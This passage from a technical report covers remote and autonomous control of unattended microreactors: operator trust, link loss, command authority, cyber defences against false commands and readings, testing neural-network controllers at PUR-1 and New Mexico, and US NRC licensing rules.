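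### Measuring trust

An overseer who trusts the software too much accepts a wrong diagnosis without checking the readings. One who trusts it too little orders unnecessary shutdowns or overrides a correct decision. Calibrated trust lies between the two and changes with the software's reliability, for instance after a sensor fails.

Questionnaires record how much people say they trust a system, which may differ from how much they rely on it. Counting their decisions measures reliance directly. For example, three overseers could each review 100 recommendations in a simulator, 80 of them correct and 20 wrong.

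| Overseer | Accepts correct advice | Accepts wrong advice | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% |
| Ben | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 86% |
| Chris | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 65% |

Ana accepts all the advice. Chris accepts 75% of both the correct and the wrong advice, so Chris's scepticism doesn't depend on whether the software is right. Only Ben tells good advice from bad, accepting 90% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice. Ana's total is nearly as high as Ben's only because most of the advice was correct, so an overall score is a poor measure of trust.

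Twenty wrong recommendations are also too few to measure precisely how often Ben accepts bad advice. His true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. Wrong advice is rare in real operation, so trainers have to plant it in simulator sessions, and people who expect planted errors are more suspicious than they would be during a real night shift. Trainers can test whether trust follows reliability by making the software less accurate halfway through a session, without announcing it, and counting how many decisions pass before the overseer starts checking more.

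Overseers get little practice on the job. If five people share the post, each handles about 16 alarms a year, of which only one or two are real. With ten equally common kinds of fault, an overseer would see each kind about once in seven years. For this reason, Morrow and Hughes Green recommend regular training with realistic simulation. They add that the developer or vendor may run the training instead of the company operating the reactors, which can make it harder for the company to maintain its own knowledge of its plant.

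### Experiments on people and automation

In the best-known experiment on overtrust, in 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers without pilot training perform a simplified flying task while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. Volunteers who had only the engines to watch did not show this effect, so the cause was probably how the others divided their attention, which someone overseeing twenty reactors also has to do.

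Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in 2014 and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people did worse when the automation failed. Their performance fell most when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In a study published in 2020, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear simulator and did not find it. The simulator was closer to a reactor control room than the laboratory tasks in most of the earlier experiments. But the operators knew one plant deeply, and someone overseeing a scattered fleet may know each reactor less well.

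Showing operators the software's confidence can help them supervise a reactor. In a 2006 study, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave 30 flight instructors a sometimes inaccurate decision aid for dealing with ice on an aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence updated from moment to moment had fewer stalls due to ice, and more readily reversed a response that wasn't working, than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. That favours showing operators a current error range for each reactor over giving a single accuracy figure in the training manual.

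Explaining an AI system's answers doesn't always help people make better decisions. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong, and they did no better than when it showed only a confidence score. Reactor supervisors have more training and more at stake, so the effect may be smaller for them. Still, a designer can't assume that a faithful explanation improves decisions without testing it on the people who will use it.

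None of these experiments put one person in charge of many unattended reactors. The NRC has a suitable tool, Rancor Microworld, a simplified simulator from Idaho National Laboratory that can display several reactor units with digital procedures. Agarwal's project also planned a training programme, and a graphical interface for tests with people at Purdue's reactor. A useful trial would have each participant supervise twenty simulated plants for a full shift, with one real fault and mostly false alarms, and compare displays with and without confidence figures and explanations.

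### When the link is slow or lost

The fast control loop should run at the reactor, with the remote centre sending only setpoints, so that a delay in the link matters little. The delay would matter a great deal if the centre turned the control drums directly. In Agarwal's simulations of Purdue's reactor, a PID loop that acted every 20 seconds instead of every second had about 30 times the mean squared error, and the error of one predictive controller grew about sixfold.

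Slow links can also leave an overseer unsure whether a command arrived. Suppose a reactor is at 80% and the overseer sends "raise power by 5 points". The reactor goes to 85%, but the acknowledgement gets lost, so the overseer sends the command again and the reactor goes to 90%. If the command had been "go to 85%", sending it twice would have done no harm. Each command should also carry a number, so that the site can recognise duplicates, and an expiry time, so that a delayed command is not carried out after conditions at the plant have changed. The display should show the age of every reading, because frozen readings look much like those from a steady reactor. NRC research on failing digital displays led to guidance on how a plant's interfaces should help staff detect and manage such faults.

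To detect a lost link, the centre can send a short message every 10 seconds, and the site can declare the link lost after three missing messages in a row. If 1% of messages go missing at random, each site will declare a working link lost about once every four months, and this will happen somewhere in the fleet about once every six days. Stopping a reactor every time its link is declared lost would be a mistake. Even a link that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If those hours were spread over nine outages and each led to a three-day shutdown, the reactor would lose 27 days of output.

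An autonomous reactor that loses its link to its remote supervisors should discard any remote request it has not yet started, follow the last approved schedule and raise power no further than that schedule allows. How long this can continue depends on the risk of an unnoticed fault. If there is one fault per 1,000 days, and missing a fault is 200 times as bad as an unneeded shutdown, the expected harm from each day without supervision equals that of 0.2 unneeded shutdowns. Running alone for up to about five days would therefore do less expected harm than stopping, even if the controller could handle no faults by itself. A reactor that depends on a person's decision to stay safe could not wait that long. Hughes Green and colleagues note that a lost link could become a safety concern wherever the plant's safety requires an operator's action, so the simplest solution is a design that requires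 none.

A second link by a different route is cheap by comparison. Two independent links that each work 99% of the time are both down for only 53 minutes a year. A satellite dish and a radio mast on the same roof are not fully independent, though, because one ice storm could disable both.

### Who is in command

Morrow and Hughes Green warn that unclear authority can lead to hesitation or conflicting actions at a critical moment. The site's own computer can prevent much of this by keeping a record of who may command the reactor and rejecting commands from anyone else. One reasonable division of authority follows.

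| Situation | Who may change power | Who may shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Link working, nobody on site | The controller, within the overseer's schedule | Overseer, controller, protection system |
| Link lost | The controller, within the last approved schedule | Controller, protection system |
| Technician has taken local control | The technician | Technician, overseer, protection system |
| Suspected intrusion | The controller, ignoring remote requests | Controller, protection system, anyone at the local panel |

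Handover also needs a procedure. The person taking over should repeat the site's name, mode, power and open alarms before the record changes, and both screens should then show that person's name. If the link fails during handover, control stays where it was unless the person in command is cut off from the reactor, in which case it passes to the controller. In shipping research that Hughes Green and colleagues cite, remote piloting was typical in open water, while skilled local crews did most of the work near shore. A reactor's owner might similarly send a crew for start-up and leave steady operation to the centre.

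The hardest question is whether the controller may refuse an overseer's command. In the Oak Ridge system described earlier, automation never overrides an operator. But Oncken, Chwasz and colleagues (2025), in *Proposed Classifications of Remote Operations for Nuclear Reactors*, suggest that local control should override any remote command that drives the plant outside its defined bounds, and then correct the plant. Oak Ridge's rule makes sense when the operator is in the building. A distant command may rest on old readings or come from an intruder, so the local controller must be able to refuse it. The controller should immediately report the refusal and the limit that caused it, or the overseer will assume that the command worked.

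### False commands

Oncken and colleagues sort remote operation into five classes by how much the distant centre can control. Unlike Hughes Green and colleagues, they count monitoring as remote operation. Each class includes the powers of the classes above it in the table.

| Class | What the centre can do | Prospects under current US security rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive data only | Already in use |
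| 2 | Send commands from a short approved list | Possible |
| 3 | Operate individual pumps, valves and other equipment that cannot affect safety | Possible |
| 4 | Control equipment that is significant for safety | Probably infeasible |
| 5 | Control safety-related equipment, such as the protection system | Probably infeasible |

Class 2 suits an unattended microreactor best, because the controller already does the detailed work. The approved list might contain start-up, planned shutdown, a power setpoint, and a choice between following demand and following a schedule. Opening a single valve would rarely qualify, because engineers would have to show that the action is safe in every possible state of the plant.

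In the example design, a command travels as follows:

1. The overseer logs in to an intermediate computer at the centre, which connects through an encrypted link to a second one at the reactor.
2. After another login with a second proof of identity, the overseer reaches a workstation on site and selects a command.
3. A small industrial computer checks that the command is on the approved list.
4. It passes the command to the plant's control system as a plain electrical signal.
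5. The control system checks the command again and starts a local program, which abandons the task if it can't finish safely.

The fourth step adds the most security. A voltage of 0 or 24 volts can signal only "off" or "on", while a current between 4 and 20 milliamps can carry a number, so 15.84 milliamps might request 74% power. An intruder who takes over the sending computer can request the wrong power but can't send a program through a current. Data leave the plant through a separate device called a data diode, which physically allows traffic in only one direction.

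Oncken and colleagues also suggest three separate checking computers, two of which must agree, and a key switch that someone has to turn in person before anyone can change their programs. The vote protects against a fault or break-in at one of the three, but not against an intruder at the workstation upstream, who could send the same false command to all of them. A sequence of commands can be harmful even if each one is on a list of safe commands. Someone who ordered a start-up and a shutdown every day would wear out the metal and leave the customer without power, so the site should also limit how often it accepts each command.

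Attackers have already targeted other infrastructure. In December 2015 Russian attackers used remote access to switch off substations in western Ukraine, and about 225,000 people lost power for around six hours. In 2024 intruders changed the setpoints of a water system in Muleshoe, Texas, and a tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes. Another Texas town, Hale Center, recorded 37,000 failed logins in four days and unplugged its system. Oncken and colleagues conclude that such attacks could have cut a reactor's output under their class 2 and 3 designs but would not have threatened its safety. They assessed these designs only on paper, and they call for a working demonstration.

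The Texas towns also had staff who could switch to manual operation, and did. An unattended reactor has nobody on site to do this, so its controller has to operate safely without the link. A controller that relies on a distant data centre for its calculations can't. Oncken and colleagues would treat such a controller as a remotely operated system, with all the protection that requires.

### False readings

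An attacker may prefer to falsify what the overseer sees. In a replay attack, the intruder records an hour of normal readings and plays them back while the plant behaves differently. Encryption and digital signatures show that a message came from the site's computer and that nobody altered it on the way. They don't protect against false readings that entered that computer through a sensor cable.

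Comparing the readings with a model can expose some of these attacks. A crude forgery, like a faulty thermocouple, would produce readings of power, flow and temperature that don't satisfy the heat balance. *Digital Twin Verification for Advanced Reactor Remote Operations* (2023) proposes using a digital twin to help remote operators judge whether incoming information is valid and whether the reactor can carry out their commands.

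At Purdue University, Konstantinos Vasili, Stylianos Chatzidakis and colleagues (2025) tested a method for detecting replayed signals on data from the university's own reactor, PUR-1. The method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of signals and then tries to reconstruct them. The network learns from normal operation how the signals move together, so it reconstructs a replayed signal badly when that signal no longer fits the others. A version of Shapley values then identifies which signals are false. The method identified the false signals and how long the falsification lasted with at least 95% accuracy when up to six signals were replayed at once.

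This is stronger evidence than a simulation would provide because the data came from a real reactor. But the researchers created the attacks themselves, and an accuracy of 95% doesn't indicate how many alarms would be false at a site that may never be attacked. Attacks are far rarer than equipment faults, so even with a false-alarm rate of 1% a day, nearly every alarm would be false. A recording of every signal in the plant from the same hour would also be harder to detect, because the signals would agree with each other.

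A small, unannounced test could expose such a recording. Suppose the controller turns a drum just enough to add a reactivity of 0.0001. With the delayed neutron fraction used earlier, power should jump by about 1.6% almost at once, which is about three times the scatter of a sensor with 0.5% noise. An old recording would not show this jump. The trusted part of the system has to choose the test times at random, since an intruder who knew the schedule could add a matching jump to the false readings.

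## Testing the controller before it runs alone

Before a controller runs a reactor unattended, its developers need to know how it behaves with the sensors, delays and chain reaction of a real reactor. In July 2026 a US team announced a test of this kind on PUR-1, Purdue University's reactor.

### The PUR-1 trial

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes the trial, which the laboratory ran with Purdue and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The trial used a real-time link between high-performance computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud site in Virginia. DeepLynx, a data and control platform, sent commands to an auxiliary rod in the reactor.

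The team first adjusted the power with a digital control loop. It then made the loop more autonomous by adding a reinforcement learning model, which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The researchers held the reactor steady from Idaho Falls by evening out small fluctuations, and nobody at Purdue moved a control rod by hand. The reactor's own safety systems could override the commands throughout.

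The laboratory calls this a first, but Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, limits that claim to the United States. Neither the laboratory's announcement nor Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) gives the power level, the size of the adjustments, the duration or the tracking error. The description suggests small adjustments around a steady power level, which are much easier than following a changing demand.

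*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) almost certainly describes the same auxiliary rod. The rod contains indium foils in a sealed plastic container, and a motor moves it up and down in the reactor pool. It changes reactivity slightly by displacing some of the water that slows the reactor's neutrons. Its controller is separate from the one that runs PUR-1's three control rods. Readings leave the reactor through a one-way link, and the digital twin can send commands only to the auxiliary rod. This separation limits what a bad command can do and makes PUR-1 a good place to test unproven software.

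PUR-1's licence allows up to 10 kilowatts of heat, according to *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025). Delayed neutrons behave the same way at 10 kilowatts as at 10 megawatts, so the trial did test control over neutrons, with noisy detectors and network delays. But it could test almost nothing that depends on heat. In an earlier experiment, the pool warmed by about 0.2 °C an hour. At the illustrative feedback of 0.00002 per degree used earlier, an hour of warming changes reactivity by 0.000004. Very little xenon builds up, and decay heat after shutdown starts at about 650 watts. The reactor also has no coolant pumps to coordinate, no fuel close to a temperature limit and no changing demand to meet.

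### How accurate the digital twin is

Theos and colleagues compared several parts of PUR-1's digital twin with measurements. They mapped the neutron flux by placing more than 60 gold foils at the edge of the core and measuring how radioactive each became. A detailed simulation of the flux takes at least 18 minutes per case, so they trained a neural network on about 2,500 simulations to produce the same map almost instantly.

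| Prediction | Compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Power over complete operating cycles | Reactor instruments | 9.2% |
| Power from the kinetics equations alone | Operating records | 6.89% |
| Neutron flux, detailed simulation | Gold foils | 6.75% |
| Neutron flux, neural network | Detailed simulation | 3.62% |
| Neutron flux, neural network | Gold foils | 17.81% |
| Water temperature near the pool's surface | A line fitted to earlier measurements | 1.37% |

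The neural network's error was about five times larger against the foils than against the simulation it was trained on. Testing it only on simulated data would have made a developer far too confident in it.

The temperature result is less impressive than it looks. If the 1.37% is a percentage of the temperature in degrees Celsius, it equals nearly 0.4 °C, and the pool warmed by only 1 °C during the five-hour experiment.

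In the test with the 9.2% error, power twice rose from zero to 10%, then to 65%, and fell back to zero. Theos and colleagues attribute the error mainly to possible miscalibration of the rods' effect on reactivity, and to errors that pass from one model to the next. A controller that smooths out small fluctuations can tolerate this error because each new reading corrects it, but a planner that relies on the twin to decide whether a large power increase is safe cannot, since power forecast to reach 100% could actually reach 109%.

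Purdue University's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* gives a much better figure, 99%. That is the accuracy of a learning algorithm's predictions of one indicator of how steadily the reactor produces power, not of the whole twin.

The twin also has to keep up with PUR-1, which produces new data every second. Encrypting, sending and decrypting the data takes 0.39 seconds on average, which leaves 0.61 seconds for calculation. The power and reactivity models run within that time, but drawing the three-dimensional flux map sometimes takes longer, so the display can lag slightly behind the reactor. The tests also exposed a problem that a simulation would probably have missed. The ultrasonic sensor that measures the auxiliary rod's position picked up reflections from nearby objects, and the team had to move the sensor.

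### Starting a simulated microreactor from another state

A test bed at the University of New Mexico can test some of what PUR-1 cannot, but only in simulation. *Testing and Demonstration of Remote and Autonomous Control Architecture* (El-Genk and Schriener, 2026) describes a controller for the VSLLIM, an unbuilt sodium-cooled microreactor designed to produce 1 to 10 megawatts of heat. One computer simulates the reactor, a second runs the controller, and a third, in another building, serves as the operator's terminal.

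The controller is called SAC-FNN, short for soft actor-critic with a feedforward neural network. The actor is a network with three inputs: reactor power, the temperature of the sodium leaving the core, and the sodium's flow rate. It outputs a mean and a standard deviation, which define a bell curve of possible control rod positions. During training, the software draws a position at random from this curve and moves the rods towards it at up to 0.125 millimetres per second. A critic network predicts the reward, as in the drum controllers described earlier, and training shifts the actor towards positions with higher predictions. In its standard form, the method maximises the expected value of

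$$\sum_t \gamma^t\left[r_t+\alpha H_t\right]$$

where r is the reward at each step, H measures how random the actor's choice is, and α sets how much that randomness is worth. The factor γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The bonus for randomness is what "soft" refers to, and it keeps the actor from settling too early on a mediocre habit. The algorithm also stores experience from all its earlier runs and keeps learning from it.

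El-Genk and Schriener trained the networks to reproduce one start-up by a conventional controller, from 0.5 to 10 megawatts. Only six of the 25 training runs produced networks that could complete it, 13 networks in all. Their rod positions stayed within 1.6% of the target. In real-time tests, one network levelled off at 9.8 megawatts and another at 9.93. At best, the networks match this simpler conventional controller, although they learned to raise power gradually without the explicit rule that it needs.

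Earlier versions of the controller had learned from recorded start-ups instead of by controlling the simulator. These networks predicted rod positions very accurately on test data. But when the researchers connected them to the simulated reactor, one levelled the power off at 6.37 megawatts instead of 10, and others raised it too fast. Small errors in rod position changed the power, which gave the networks inputs unlike any in their training data, and they had never learned to correct themselves.

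On 29 October 2025, two graduate students at Purdue, Zachery Dahm and Konstantinos Vasili, started up the simulated reactor over the internet. They ordered the removal of the emergency shutdown rods, confirmed that the reactor was critical and asked for 1 megawatt, which it reached after about an hour and a half. The remote desktop software then logged them out because it kept changing its passcode. When they got back in and asked for 2 megawatts, power rose to 2.58 and fell back to about 2.2. They then asked for 4 megawatts and got about 4.5.

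The remote link worked but the power control was poor, though El-Genk and Schriener call the start-up successful. An overshoot of 0.58 megawatts is only 6% of what the core can produce, so it would probably do no damage. But a lasting error of 10% or more at a requested power level is far worse than a PID loop should allow. The network's training covered only the climb to 10 megawatts. The three inputs also don't include the requested power, which may help explain the lasting error.

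The researchers repeated the test with all four of their larger networks. The one the students had used overshot the most. The best reached exactly 2 megawatts and then 4.06, although it had the same structure as the students' choice and had trained on the same start-up. None of these simulations included sensor noise.

### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose a controller fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

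$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to 4.7/n, and the developer needs about 47,000 trials to reach 1 in 10,000. The approximation is poor for very small n, where the exact formula gives 26% for ten successes and 95% for one. The success at PUR-1 shows that the arrangement can work, but counted as a single trial it rules out only failure rates above 95%.

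The full VSLLIM start-up takes about seven hours, so 30,000 in a row would take 24 years. A thousand computers could simulate them in nine days. But the trials must differ in the ways that real start-ups will, such as in sensor errors, fuel age and initial temperature. If the controller and simulator contain no randomness, repeating one start-up 30,000 times gives the same result each time and counts as only one trial.

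A controller can perform well at two settings and badly at one between them. Agarwal simulated a predictive controller with a neural network for PUR-1. Its mean squared error was 0.0006 when it acted every second, 2.09 when it acted every five seconds and 0.0013 when it acted every ten. A developer who had tried only one and ten seconds would have missed the jump at five, which Agarwal's slides don't explain.

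Simulated trials also count only as far as the simulator is right. Let δ be the probability that a trial succeeds in the simulator but would fail on the reactor. Then

$$p_{\text{real}}\le p_{\text{sim}}+\delta$$

Thirty thousand simulated successes limit the first term to 0.01%. To limit δ, engineers have to run the same manoeuvres on the real reactor and in the simulator. If they do this 300 times and no manoeuvre succeeds only in the simulator, δ is at most 1%, again with 95% confidence. The bound on real failures is then 1.01%, and nearly all of it comes from the 300 real trials, so another million simulations would hardly lower it.

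### Proving properties of a neural network

Formal verification uses proof instead of testing a sample of inputs. An engineer states a property, such as "whenever power is 2 to 5% too high, the drums turn inwards", and a program proves that it holds for every input in that range or looks for an input that breaks it.

Take a tiny network with two inputs: e, the percentage by which power exceeds demand, and r, how fast that excess is changing in percent per second. It computes an inward drum speed u in degrees per second:

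$$h_1=\max(0,\,e+r),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,e-2r),\qquad u=0.1\,h_1-0.02\,h_2$$

Let e lie between 2 and 5, and r between −1 and 1. Then h₁ is at least 1 and h₂ is at most 7, so u is at least 0.1 − 0.14 = −0.04. This bound doesn't rule out a negative speed, which would turn the drums outwards. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which occurs at e = 2, with the highest h₂, which occurs at e = 5. The program therefore splits the range and repeats the calculation on each part.

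| Range of e | Lowest h₁ | Highest h₂ | Lower bound on u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 2.75 | 1 | 4.75 | 0.005 |
| 2.75 to 3.5 | 1.75 | 5.5 | 0.065 |
| 3.5 to 5 | 2.5 | 7 | 0.11 |

All three bounds are positive, so the drums turn inwards for every combination of inputs in the range, including the infinitely many that tests would not cover.

Larger networks need many more splits. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues checked collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, each with 300 neurons, and proved some properties and found inputs that violated others. The smaller SAC-FNN networks have 192 neurons in their hidden layers, use the same max(0, x) function and have only three inputs, so they should be well suited to this method. A language model with hundreds of millions of parameters is far harder to verify, so it makes more sense to verify the filter that checks its commands.

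A proof about the network does not cover the whole plant. The drums could always turn in the right direction but so hard that the power oscillates. To rule that out, the program has to combine the network with a model of the reactor and calculate every state the two could reach. The calculated set of states tends to grow with each time step until it is too large to prove anything, and the result depends on how accurate the reactor model is. If a thermocouple reads low, the proof still holds for the reported temperature, but the fuel may be too hot.

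### Creating faults on purpose

Real faults are rare, so developers have to create them. Purdue's project has tested its software with extra sensor noise and small false offsets in the readings. Chatzidakis (2026) notes that a shortage of data from abnormal conditions can limit how well such software learns. Agarwal proposes a wider set of tests at PUR-1 for the ACORN controller. After checking steady running and power changes, engineers would make a sensor drift, disturb the auxiliary rod's position, insert false data, and slow the remote operator's link until it failed. One test would combine false data with a failing link. In another, reactivity would change without warning, and the controller would have to detect the change and return the reactor to normal. As of March 2026, the hardware demonstration was still in progress.

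The number of test cases grows quickly. Ten sensors with four kinds of fault each, tested at five power levels and three fuel ages, make 600 cases. Testing every pair of simultaneous sensor faults adds 10,800 more. Simulation can cover them all. A smaller set can run on the real control computer connected to a simulated plant, which adds real timing and communication faults. A few can run on the reactor itself. In those tests, engineers should falsify only the controller's copy of a reading, so the protection system still receives the true one.

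Engineers need to set a pass criterion for each case in advance. For a stuck thermocouple, the criterion might require that the fuel stay below its limit, that the controller hold or reduce power within 30 seconds, and that the log record the correct reason. The test for a lost link should include the operator. When data stop arriving, the New Mexico terminal keeps plotting the last known values and logs the loss, so the test could measure how long the operator takes to notice.

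Fault-injection tests measure the share of faults a controller handles badly. Its failure rate in service also depends on how often those faults occur. If it mishandles 2 of every 100 stuck sensors and each reactor has one stuck sensor every five years, each reactor will have one mishandled fault every 250 years on average, and a fleet of twenty will have one every 12.5 years. Nobody knows well how often sensors will stick in a new design.

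### Running in the shadow of human operators

In shadow running, the controller receives live data from a working reactor and calculates commands, but operators or an older controller run the plant. This tests the controller on real noise, drift and missing data without risk to the reactor. Engineers then study where its commands differed from the ones actually given. A difference doesn't always mean the controller is wrong, since two different drum movements can both be safe, or the operator may have made a mistake.

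Three months of shadow running yields nearly 8 million decisions, at one per second, but perhaps ten start-ups and a couple of faults. Even if the controller handles all ten start-ups perfectly, its true failure rate on start-ups could be as high as 26%.

The method also can't reveal errors that build up, because the controller's commands never affect the reactor. The New Mexico network that stopped at 6.37 megawatts would probably have looked excellent in a shadow test. Each time it chose a slightly wrong rod position, the reactor would have kept running correctly, so the network's next inputs would still have resembled its training data.

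The next step is therefore to let the controller act within narrow limits, with operators present. In the PUR-1 trial, for example, the software could move only a weak auxiliary rod. Developers can then widen the limits in stages, for instance from 1% of full power to 5%, and then to complete power changes. At a new microreactor, the first months of operation with a crew on site would be the natural time to do this.

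### Testing again after retraining

Retraining can change every weight in a neural network, so a record of 30,000 successes applies only to the old version. Versions can differ in how accurately they control power. All four New Mexico networks handled the start-up they had trained on, but when the setting was 4 megawatts, one took the power to about 4.4 and another to 4.06.

After each retraining, engineers should rerun every earlier test, including the cases that past versions failed, and add new ones. If they train several networks and keep the one with the best results, they need to test it on new cases, because its earlier results may have been luck. The best New Mexico network stands out on two power settings, which is too few to rule out luck. After these tests, an owner can run the new version in shadow mode and install it on one reactor before the other nineteen.

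Skipping retraining is also risky. Theos and colleagues warn that models become unreliable once the reactor moves outside the conditions in their training data, and they recommend checking them regularly and retraining them when necessary. A controller that adjusts itself continuously becomes a new version with each adjustment. A verified safety filter reduces the retesting this requires. Its proof still holds when the network changes, so the new tests mainly have to check that the controller still follows demand well.

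### Scoring trustworthiness

Simulations, proofs, fault tests and shadow runs produce different kinds of evidence. *Trustworthiness modeling and evaluation for a nearly autonomous management and control system* (Wang, Dinh and Lin, 2024) proposes a way to combine such evidence into one score. The work comes from North Carolina State University and Idaho National Laboratory and concerns NAMAC, the system that diagnosed a failing pump and recommended a response.

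The researchers define trustworthiness as assurance that the system will work as expected, and divide it into reliability, security, safety, resilience, privacy and explainability. They analyze only safety further. Safety depends on whether NAMAC's recommendations are correct and arrive in time. The researchers assume the recommendations arrive in time, and divide correctness into the adequacy of NAMAC's overall structure and the adequacy of its digital twins.

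They then turn this diagram into a Bayesian network, which calculates the probability of each statement from the probabilities of the statements below it. Some of the evidence comes from development, such as how thoroughly the team validated its models. The rest comes during operation, from testing whether current conditions fall within the training data and comparing forecasts with readings. They also tighten NAMAC's checker, which now orders a shutdown if the network that estimates fuel temperature is outside its training data at the time of a check.

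A small example with invented numbers shows how the score behaves. Suppose the structure is adequate with probability 0.95 and the twins with probability 0.9. A recommendation is correct 99% of the time if both are adequate, 60% if only one is and 20% if neither is. The probability of a correct recommendation is

$$0.855\times0.99+0.14\times0.6+0.005\times0.2\approx0.93$$

The software then warns that conditions are unfamiliar. If it gives this warning in 90% of cases where the twins are inadequate and 5% of cases where they are adequate, the warning lowers the probability that they are adequate from 0.9 to 0.33, and the score drops to 0.71.

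The score responds sensibly to the warning, but it depends on the 60% figure, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. If the right figure were 30%, the score before the warning would be 0.89 instead of 0.93. After the warning it would be 0.52 instead of 0.71, so the guess matters more once the warning has arrived, when the operator most needs the score. Wang and colleagues argue that their method helps to expose such subjective inputs, which is a better reason to use it than the score itself.

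### A short assurance case

An assurance case presents the evidence as an argument that other people can challenge. It divides a precise claim into smaller ones and lists the evidence and remaining doubts for each. Suppose a developer claims that a controller can run a particular microreactor between 40% and 100% power for up to five days without supervision while keeping the fuel below its limit. The evidence might look like this.

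| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The controller keeps the limit in normal operation | 30,000 varied simulated runs without a failure; a proof about the safety filter | Both rely on a model of the reactor |
| The model matches the reactor | 300 manoeuvres on both, with no failure that the model missed | Up to 1% of manoeuvres could still differ |
| The controller copes with faults | All 600 single sensor faults passed | Two faults at once |
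| The protection system stops the reactor if the controller fails | Separate equipment; tests show at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands | A cause that affects both systems |
| The installed software is the version that passed | A digital fingerprint of the program; a full retest after retraining | Changes to sensors or equipment |

The claims support each other only if their doubts are separate. From the first two rows, the chance that the controller lets the fuel pass its limit is at most about 1% per manoeuvre. If the protection system then fails once in 1,000 times, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100,000. But suppose that 5% of the controller's failures have a cause that also disables the protection system. The chance becomes

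$$0.01\times(0.05+0.95\times0.001)\approx0.0005$$

or about 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times worse. Nearly all of the remaining risk now comes from the shared cause, and making the controller's software more accurate might not reduce it at all.

A reviewer might point out that the controller and the protection system use thermocouples from the same batch, which could all drift low together. That possibility weakens three rows of the table: the model may have matched the reactor only because it was calibrated with the same faulty readings, the fault tests covered only one sensor at a time, and the protection system would act too late. The developer could fit a different kind of temperature sensor to the protection system, or limit the claim to 80% power, where the fuel is cool enough to allow for the drift.

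## What regulators require when no operator is on site

The controller's assurance case would be a small part of a US licence application for an unattended reactor. Under the NRC's newest rule, and another it has proposed, the developer first calculates how much radiation a person near the site could receive after a serious accident if no operator acted. If the dose stays below a limit, the NRC relaxes many of its requirements for operators. It has few requirements for the software that would do the operators' routine work.

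### Part 53 and plants that need no rescue

Part 53 of the NRC's regulations is open to reactors of every size and type. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* describes it as the first new licensing framework since 1989. It took effect on 29 April 2026, according to slides from the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association.

Part 53 classes a plant as an "interaction-dependent-mitigation" facility if people must act to limit the harm from an accident, and as a "self-reliant-mitigation" facility if they need not. In the NRC's 2024 draft, a plant counted as self-reliant only if it met its dose limits without human action and no credible human error could disable the features it relied on. Staff at a self-reliant plant can work under a general licence, which covers everyone who meets its conditions, so the NRC does not examine and license each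 person.

The controller can still matter under Part 53 because of how applicants assess risk. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains that probabilistic risk assessment is central to Part 53 but mostly supplements other analysis under the older rules. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs and multiply that frequency by the chance that the defences fail. If a controller drives the reactor past a limit once in ten years and the protection system fails once in 1,000 demands, both fail together about once in 10,000 years. If the controller crossed the limit only once in 50 years, the combined failure rate would fall to about once in 50,000 years.

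This gives the developer credit for a better controller only if there is evidence for its failure rate. Under the rule of three used for test runs, the developer needs 30 reactor-years without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the controller crosses a limit less than once in ten years, and a new design has no such record.

### Part 57 and the 1 rem test

Part 57 is a proposed, simpler licensing route for small reactors whose accidents would do little harm. The NRC set out the proposal on 1 May in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). It expects to issue an operating licence within 6 to 12 months of accepting a complete application, if construction and any hearings stay on schedule.

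President Trump's order of May 2025 set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rule, Part 57. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that officials said in March they were on target. The White House office that reviews regulations had the proposed version for 56 days, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), and Part 57 was still a proposal in early November. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) describes two notices that the NRC published on deadline day, but neither was Part 57. The requirements below come from the May proposal, and the final rule may change them.

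To use Part 57, a developer must show that an accident would give no member of the public more than 1 rem, or 10 millisieverts. That is about three times what an average American receives from natural sources in a year. The calculation assumes that a person is at the worst spot outside the controlled area in unfavourable weather, that nobody evacuates or shelters, and that one piece of safety equipment fails. The NRC uses the figure to judge designs and does not treat it as an acceptable exposure.

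A rough calculation shows how demanding the limit is. For someone breathing contaminated air, the dose is

$$D=S\cdot\frac{\chi}{Q}\cdot B\cdot K$$

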